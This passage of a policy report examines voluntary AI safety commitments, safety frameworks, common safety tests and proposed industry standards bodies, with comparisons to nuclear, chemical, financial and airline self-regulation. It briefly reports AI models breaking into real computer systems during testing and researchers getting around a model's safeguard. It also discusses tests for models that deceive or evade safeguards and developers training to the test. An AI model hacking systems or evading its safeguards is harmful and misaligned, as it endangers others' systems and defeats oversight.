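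WANO has less power over its members than INPO has, because WANO's members have no common insurer that charges more after a poor review and no common regulator that can close a plant. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was a member when three of the plant's reactors melted down in 2011. Afterwards, WANO made its reviews more frequent, aiming to visit every plant at least once every four years, and gave more attention to preparing for severe accidents.

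AI firms face only a few of the pressures that make nuclear reviews effective:

| Pressure on US nuclear operators | Situation of frontier developers |
|---|---|
| One company's accident threatens the whole industry | Partly the same, but customers may also move to a rival |
| An insurer owned by the industry rewards good reviews | No equivalent |
| Every operator helps to pay for a major accident | No equivalent |
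| Chief executives know how their peers' plants did | Public rankings exist, but no confidential grades based on inside access |
| A regulator can close a plant | No US agency licenses frontier models |

Competition widens the gap. In 1979 most American utilities had a regional monopoly, so an engineer could help another company's plant without losing his employer any customers. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same people, and a reviewer from a rival would learn things worth billions.

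They could still borrow INPO's way of dividing up information. A third-party evaluator could give the developer a full report, tell a government body about any serious danger, and give insurers and large customers only a grade. This would protect most trade secrets, and bad results could lose the developer sales, since banks and hospitals could refuse to buy a model with a poor grade. But everyone outside the developer would have to trust a grade they could not check, whereas the plants INPO reviewed also had a regulator's inspectors in them.

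## Joint safety commitments and whether firms keep them

Companies can also make joint safety promises without agreeing to inspections. Such promises are far easier to arrange than a nuclear-style review, and AI companies have made them at the White House in 2023, in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House and in Paris in 2026. None of these agreements includes a penalty for breaking it, so it isn't obvious why signing one would change what a company does.

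A public promise gives outsiders something to check. At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers agreed to let testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from the following April that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Public promises also create peer pressure, because once one company publishes its safety rules, customers and employees of its rivals can ask those companies to publish their own. Legislators may also find it easier to require something that leading companies already claim to do.

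Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that the Seoul agreement would speed up shared standards, help the public judge individual companies and inform policymaking. But a promise can also do harm if it makes a careless company look careful or gives a government an excuse not to legislate.

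### From one company's policy to a legal duty

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a commitment that spread from one firm to others. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. It consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) says that it hoped to start a "race to the top", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

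On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies at the Seoul summit each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company would measure severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If no safeguard was enough, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty signatories from six countries, including the United States and China.

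The table shows which signatories have published frameworks, based on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and which have not, based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Country | Signatories | Published a framework by late 2025 | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | 0 | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | Samsung Electronics |
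| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral AI |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 8 |

IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither. Nine of the eleven signatories in the United States kept the promise, compared with three of the nine elsewhere. No Chinese signatory had published a framework, though Chinese companies have made similar commitments at home.

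Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the summit, so the Seoul agreement could have prompted at most nine of the twelve. Nine of the seventeen companies without a framework produced one, which is still a decent result for a promise with no penalty. Some of them might have done so anyway, to keep up with Anthropic or to prepare for new laws.

The signatories had promised to do more than publish a document, however. METR checked what each of the twelve frameworks contained and found that only six set capability thresholds and gave conditions for halting both development and deployment. These six came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. By this stricter standard, fewer than a third of the signatories had done what they agreed to do.

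Legislators then made frameworks compulsory for some developers. Under the EU's AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, and New York passed a related law, the RAISE Act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for all three.

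California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. A $1 million fine is trivial for the largest developers. The rule also puts companies that write precise commitments at a disadvantage, because their violations are easier to catch than those of a company that promises only to act "as appropriate". Anthropic now has a separate document for its legal duties, so the law may not cover the more ambitious promises in its voluntary policy.

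### When a promise becomes expensive

Anthropic's original policy implied that the company would stop developing or deploying a model if it could not keep the risks acceptably low. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing mainly that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. Askell and colleagues had described this collective action problem in 2019.

Anthropic's commitment had always been weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

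The thresholds were also hard to apply. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Outsiders have little chance of holding a company to its threshold if the company itself can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

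By Anthropic's own account, the policy did change its conduct where the burden of complying was moderate. The company says the need to comply pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated with other safeguards in May 2025. It also says some other developers have since added similar filters. Anthropic kept its own protections when it rewrote the policy.

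Williams and Freund report that, under the new version, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. But peer pressure can also weaken standards. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that they will now copy its retreat without copying the regular risk reports it introduced at the same time.

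### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Fourteen of the sixteen companies were American. The commitments included red-teaming, information sharing, public reporting and securing model weights (the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy of the model). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024.

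Researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used external red-teaming. For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, two of them separately searched the company's public documents and gave a point only if they found enough evidence. The two agreed in 76% of cases and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper gives 22.9% in another place, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and nobody scored above 66.7%.)

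The results on information sharing bear most directly on collaboration:

| Indicator | Companies with a point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Joined a forum or other mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Shared information with other companies | 9 |
| Belonged to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shared non-public information with a government | 2 |

All sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US government. Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that this consortium shared information about risks, so companies needed something else, usually membership of the Frontier Model Forum, to earn the point for sharing such information. The scoring ended three months before the Forum's members signed their sharing agreement, so it cannot show whether that agreement improved sharing.

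Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The point for sharing information on risks mostly rewarded membership itself, but it explains only about 3 percentage points of that gap. Early signing doesn't seem to explain it either. Inflection AI, the only company in the first group of signatories that never joined the Forum, scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed two months later. The most likely explanation is still that the Forum's entry requirements select for companies that would have scored higher anyway.

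A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some points were also too easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

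A more basic limitation is that the study has no baseline, so a company that was already red-teaming its models in June 2023 got the same point as one that started because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

A high score is also weak evidence of how a company behaves under pressure. OpenAI scored highest, but in 2026 its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier.

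### How much the frameworks promise

A company can keep every promise in its safety framework and still be careless if it promised very little. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from a scheme that SaferAI helped to devise, which draws on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. With each score, the researchers quoted the relevant passage and suggested an improvement.

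Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve frameworks on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
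| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The peer ceiling estimates how much companies could raise their scores on paper just by copying each other, so it is the most useful number here for judging collaboration. If they did, the typical framework would score three times as high. All twelve frameworks are public, so companies could have copied them without any agreement, but they mostly haven't. This suggests that not knowing what rivals do isn't the main obstacle. The gap is widest in governance, even though other industries offer ready-made examples. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audits.

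Much of the wording leaves companies free to decide later. A typical framework says that the company "may consider" pausing development, without specifying who would decide. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors. If every company promises only to be no more dangerous than its rivals, they can all become more dangerous at the same pace without breaking their promises.

These grades are based on documents, and a company might take precautions that it never wrote down or ignore the ones that it did. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. Cohere scored low partly because its framework focuses more on problems such as malware and discriminatory output than on catastrophes.

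Companies also keep revising the documents. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. SaferAI's researchers found that some companies had weakened earlier commitments without clearly justifying the change, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company was responding to new evidence or backing out of its promise.

### The White House accord of September 2026

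On 29 September 2026, after several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into real systems, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking into systems.
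2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". But the accord does not provide for companies to examine one another. Each layer is either part of the company or an auditor working with it. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices.

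The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law later might make sense. But Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse. The accord could therefore delay the law it is supposed to prepare for.

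Compliance with the accord became easier to check on 3 December, when the companies and the government agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then. Anthropic and OpenAI have already brought in outside evaluators, so hiring an auditor will be a better test of the other four companies.

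### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on 9 November 2026, involves more countries and covers more issues. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is firmer about some duties than others.

Frontier developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to install mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. A company could easily use these conditions to refuse an evaluator's request.

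Other passages require less. Developers "acknowledge" the danger that people will strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and they "recognize the importance" of monitoring, red-teaming and reporting lines that protect their own researchers. The signatories commit in general terms to early warning systems and to sharing information between companies, but on specific reports of serious incidents they only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They do agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could make companies' safety claims much easier to compare.

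Reports differ on who signed the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies and six countries, as does *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (Haber, 2026), which relied on a Canadian government statement. The Dutch government lists nine companies and nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration is open to new signatories, which may explain the extra countries but not the missing company.

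Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada and several European companies, among them Mistral, which had not kept its Seoul promise by late 2025. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign. Neither list contains a Chinese company, so the Paris Call is a collaboration between companies in friendly countries and, unlike the Seoul agreement, does not include companies from both of the main rivals, the United States and China.

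Critics focused on enforcement. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration lacked enforcement power, and noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to its contents but told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

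| | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 20, from six countries | 6, all American | 9 or 10, from six or seven countries |
| Easiest promise to check | Publish a safety framework | Appoint an outside auditor | Publish evaluation results in a standard format |
| Deadline | February 2025 | December 2026 and January 2027 | None |
| Penalty in the agreement | None | None | None |

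The Seoul agreement had some use even without a penalty, because it specified a document and a date, and anyone could see who had failed to deliver. The Paris Call's lack of deadlines may therefore matter as much as its lack of penalties, because a company that has published no evaluation results by the end of 2027 could still say it is working on them.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

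Responsible Care is one of the best-studied examples of an industry promising to behave better. It required members of the main US chemical trade association to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. During the 1990s, members assessed their own progress, and the programme did not require outside certification.

Using US government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, King and Lenox (2000) found that members of the chemical industry's self-regulation program cut pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

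Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They tried to remove the selection effect by comparing plants owned by members of a self-regulation programme with statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members. Membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase put members three to four years behind.

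A promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution, possibly because membership protected companies from criticism, so they felt less pressure from neighbours, customers and regulators. An AI company could likewise use its signature on the Paris Call to protect itself from criticism.

The programme did much better on accidents than on pollution. In a companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents at a plant by about two-thirds. The same companies had made both promises and faced no sanctions for breaking either. The results probably differed because an explosion can damage the company's own plant and injure its workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

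If AI companies respond to similar incentives, they should be more willing to keep promises that protect their own business, such as guarding model weights against theft. Promises that mainly protect outsiders would need more enforcement. The trade association began to require independent certification in the 2000s, after the years these studies cover, and the White House accord includes outside auditors from the start. But the accord does not require auditors to publish their findings, and it specifies no consequence for failing an audit.

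## Common safety tests and an industry standards body

The White House accord requires each company to hire an outside auditor, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Six companies could therefore each hire a different auditor and pass tests that measure different things.

A common test makes results comparable, which AISI's and Anthropic's incident rates were not. It also saves work. If 200 banks each check the same 10 models, they will run 2,000 tests in total, while a single testing body could run 10 and publish the results. A hospital that employs no AI specialists can also write a minimum grade into a contract.

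Companies that rely on one common safety test all have the same blind spots, so they need to keep their own tests as well.

### How AILuminate grades a model

MLCommons, a non-profit known for comparing the speed of AI hardware, released a common safety test called AILuminate in December 2024. Engineers from Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm worked on it with academics from Stanford and Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. MLCommons has also worked with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and released a French version in February 2025. This makes AILuminate more international than the Frontier Model Forum's exchange.

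The test covers twelve kinds of hazard:

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, weapons of mass destruction |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, breaches of privacy, breaches of intellectual property |
| Dependent on context | Sexual content, specialised advice (for example on health or law) |

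An official test has four steps:

1. MLCommons sends the model about 12,000 prompts that it keeps secret. Some imitate an ordinary user and others a user who is trying to do harm.
2. The model answers each prompt once.
3. A group of other AI models, which MLCommons adapted for the purpose, judges whether each answer breaks the test's written rules.
4. MLCommons compares the share of bad answers with that of a reference system, which it bases on fairly small open-weight models.

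The last column of the next table shows what each grade would mean if the reference system gave bad answers 2% of the time.

| Grade | Bad answers compared with the reference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all answers, whatever the reference does | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times as many | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times as many | 3% to 6% |
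| Poor | More than three times as many | Over 6% |

In this example, one model graded Good might give three times as many bad answers as another with the same grade. The grades also depend on how often the reference gives bad answers. If MLCommons adopted a better reference that gave bad answers only 1% of the time, a model that had stayed at 2% would drop from Good to Fair. This helps buyers whose contracts specify Good, because the requirement gets stricter as the technology improves.

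In the first results, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models, Google's small Gemma 2 and one of Microsoft's Phi models received a grade of Very Good. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the largest of Meta's Llama models received Good. OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, received Poor, and no model received Excellent. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so a buyer in late 2026 would need grades for the newer ones.

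Even an up-to-date grade would leave out a lot. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would be graded Excellent. The test uses single prompts, and Kumari reported that a November 2026 Anthropic paper argued that such tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A user can start with innocent questions and gradually change the context. Deliberate attacks also lower safety scores, which fell by about 20 percentage points on average when MLCommons tried out a jailbreak version of its test on 39 text models in October 2025. AILuminate would not have caught the worst failures of 2026, in which models broke into real computer systems, because it tests what a model writes and not what an AI agent does.

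### Training to the test

Once a grade affects sales, a company has a reason to raise the grade without improving the model. MLCommons offers developers a separate set of practice prompts, which helps them find weaknesses but also shows them what the official test is like.

Suppose a model gives bad answers to 4% of both the practice prompts and the secret ones. After its developer trains it on the practice set, it fails on 0.5% of those prompts and 2% of the secret ones. The gap shows that much of the apparent improvement was memorisation. But if the dangerous requests that real users make look little like either set, the model might still fail on 3.5% of them. The official failure rate, measured on the secret prompts, would then have halved even though the model was almost as dangerous as before.

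Secrecy is also imperfect because when MLCommons tests a model that runs on a company's own servers, the company receives the secret prompts and could record them. MLCommons can forbid this but would struggle to detect it. Frequently replacing the prompts helps more, though each new set makes it harder to compare grades from different years.

### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a standards body to test for the dangers AILuminate leaves out. The body would operate under federal oversight and work with government agencies and national laboratories, and industry would probably pay for most of it.

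The body would first set thresholds on benchmarks. Any company whose model exceeded them would count as a frontier lab, wherever it was based and whether or not its models were open. These labs would give the body their new models up to 30 days before release. The body would test for hacking and biological abilities, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) noted that, under the proposal, the body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew.

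Hassabis anticipated that developers might train their models to pass the tests. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret from developers. It would update them perhaps every three months and drop any that had become too easy.

However, the 30-day review just before release comes too late to prevent break-ins that happen while developers are still testing their models, as many did in 2026.

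The proposal followed a confrontation in June that gave companies their own reasons to want a settled procedure. According to TechCentral, Amazon researchers got around a safeguard in Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, and the US commerce secretary placed that model and Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but had to switch both models off worldwide for two weeks. It complained that the negotiation had followed no rules or protocol. Hassabis's plan would have given the government a published test to apply, but would not have removed its power to impose export controls.

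The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred something stricter. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described his preference as a federal agency like the FAA, the US aviation regulator, that could block a release from its first day.

### From public oversight to an industry-run body

By September Amodei wanted companies to start without waiting for such an agency. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps. Each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing for voluntary standards because laws take time while AI advances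 very quickly, and saying that evaluators inside the companies would make the standards easier to verify.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the three companies' work on 15 September.

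Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* added that the companies now meant to go ahead without government oversight. The most detailed summary of that report is by the journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, who gives the provisional name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would have four main tasks:

- support tests by third parties before a model's release
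- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out what developers must do to keep their earlier voluntary promises
- certify outside auditors

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. They wanted tests in addition to CAISI's but had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. If both tested the same abilities in different ways, the Authority would create some of the duplication that a common standard is supposed to remove.

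The group was also discussing possible chief executives, chairs and advisers for the Authority, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR. Nobody had yet approached some of the candidates. Appointing Barnes could create a conflict of interest, because METR evaluates these companies' models and the Authority would certify evaluators.

Accounts differ on why the government dropped out. 李 reports that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but that it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration.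 Both could be true, since the two executives' public opposition might well have weakened support for it.

The Authority does not appear to have launched. The companies hoped to open it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and none had announced an opening by early December. OpenAI has confirmed only that the companies were working on a standards body. The body's name, tasks and planned opening date come from unnamed people. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a 2 December review of the industry's calls for regulation, found no new laws and no real enforcement since Amodei's essay.

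The delay matters because the White House accord's signatories are due to hire their outside auditors by 31 December. If the Authority opens in 2027, they will have chosen their first auditors before anyone can certify those auditors.

Meanwhile, companies continue to endorse broader principles. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon went to Buckingham Palace on 4 December, when King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Unlike a test, a principle this broad would be hard for a company to fail.

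### How FINRA differs

Hassabis and the working group both took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, and those firms pay for it. But it has powers that a trade association lacks. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA can inspect, fine, suspend or expel its members, and an expelled firm can no longer do most of its business.

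FINRA also answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the case. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a firm out of business without the government reviewing the decision first.

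| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | The SEC | Federal | None at the start |
| Who takes part | Nearly all brokerage firms, by law | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Undecided |
| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly industry | Not reported |
| Penalty for failing | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no sales in the US market | Not set out |

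Without the SEC and the law that makes firms join, the Authority would share little with FINRA except industry involvement. Its small size would also weaken it. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can lose one that objects to a penalty without much harm. The Authority's three founding companies would know that it would lose much of its purpose if any one of them left.

A government overseer doesn't guarantee good supervision. FINRA's own 2009 review found that its staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford years before his roughly $7 billion fraud collapsed. The SEC failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's even larger fraud despite repeated complaints. But government backing makes oversight compulsory, which matters because the most careless companies are the least likely to accept it voluntarily.

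### The objections

Meta prefers each company to take responsibility for its own safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports Zuckerberg's view that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. The White House accord, which he signed, similarly makes "every company" responsible for developing its own technology safely, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

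Zuckerberg has a point about accidents that would mainly hurt the company that caused them. The chemical firms in Responsible Care cut accidents at their own plants but not the pollution that harmed their neighbours. A cyberattack or epidemic enabled by an AI model would be more like the pollution, because most of the victims would be outside the company.

A second group of critics fears that standards will protect the largest companies. The Canadian developer Cohere has made this charge, and David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's later plan for legislation "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. Fixed costs do take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $20 million testing bill, for example, is 0.2% of revenue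 for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 20% for one that earns $100 million.

Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier threshold and give open-source developers seats on the board. This would spare small companies most of the cost, but it would leave small models untested. In another reply to Sacks, safety advocates point out that small models can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

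Choosing the threshold would benefit the companies that do it. 李 reports that the Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, and that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round. This spares them the cost for now, but their competitors could write the rules they will have to follow later. Competition authorities have separate concerns about rivals setting standards together.

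Other critics doubt that the industry can regulate itself at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure encourages a race to the bottom, but objected that Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, expressed similar doubts in TechCentral about voluntary standards in general. He argued that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee succeeded because countries and banks faced real consequences for ignoring them. He also warned that a process limited to companies could give governments "cover to appear to be doing something".

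Supporters mostly reply that a voluntary body is a first step. Its tests could show lawmakers what works, and companies could begin before Congress agrees on anything. But Amodei no longer thinks voluntary action is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and wrote that only a legal mandate could make every company comply. The Authority would still be useful under such a law if it had working tests ready, but it would do harm if companies used its existence to argue that the law was unnecessary.

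Hassabis hoped that an American body would lead to shared international standards, but TechCentral observed that his plan gave African governments no say in which models reach their markets. It was also unclear how the body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

### The airline safety audit

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' global trade body, has run a common safety audit since 2003. Auditors check an airline against several hundred standards in areas such as flight operations, maintenance and training. The airline must correct any failings before it can join a public register, and must repeat the audit about every two years to stay on it.

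IATA is an industry body, as the Standards Authority would be, but airlines must pass its audit to be members. Many airlines also check the register before they agree to sell seats on another carrier's flights, so an airline that fails the audit can lose passengers. Large AI customers could put similar pressure on developers by buying only from those that have passed a common test.

Registered airlines had about 0.92 accidents per million flights in 2024, compared with 1.70 for other airlines, according to IATA's figures, which include non-fatal accidents. But accidents are so rare that one year's figures are weak evidence. Airlines made 40.6 million flights that year and had 1.13 accidents per million overall, which implies about 27 accidents at registered airlines and 19 at the rest. Five more accidents at unregistered airlines would have raised their rate to about 2.2, and five fewer would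 have lowered it to about 1.3.

Even if registered airlines had fewer accidents than unregistered ones for many years, that would not show that the audit prevents accidents. Registered airlines are more likely to be large international carriers with newer aircraft, well-equipped airports and strict national regulators. They would probably have fewer accidents even if IATA had never audited them.

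Excluding weak airlines also lowers the average accident rate without making any flight safer. Suppose ten airlines fly equally often. Eight of them have one accident per million flights and two have three, so the average is 1.4. If the two worst fail the audit and are excluded, the average for the rest falls to 1. Passengers who can choose between airlines benefit from knowing which ones passed, but those who have to fly with the two that failed are in as much danger as before.

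The Standards Authority could plan a better comparison. Before it opens, an independent tester could give the same secret test to its founders and to outside developers, then test both groups again a year later with new prompts of equal difficulty to see which had improved more.

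## Shared software, protocols and data for running AI at scale

Companies share connection standards and code to make AI systems cheaper to run, which audits and safety promises don't do. Some have also trained models together for this purpose while keeping their data private. Companies collaborate in these ways more readily than they share jailbreaks or test results, and the effects are easier to measure because they are changes in speed or cost.

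### One protocol instead of a thousand connectors

A language model on its own only produces text. To look up an order or file a bug report, it needs a connection to other software, and developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application and a tool. Connecting 20 applications to 50 tools this way takes 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs to support the protocol only once, which takes 70 implementations. *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, uses this reasoning to explain the success of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024.

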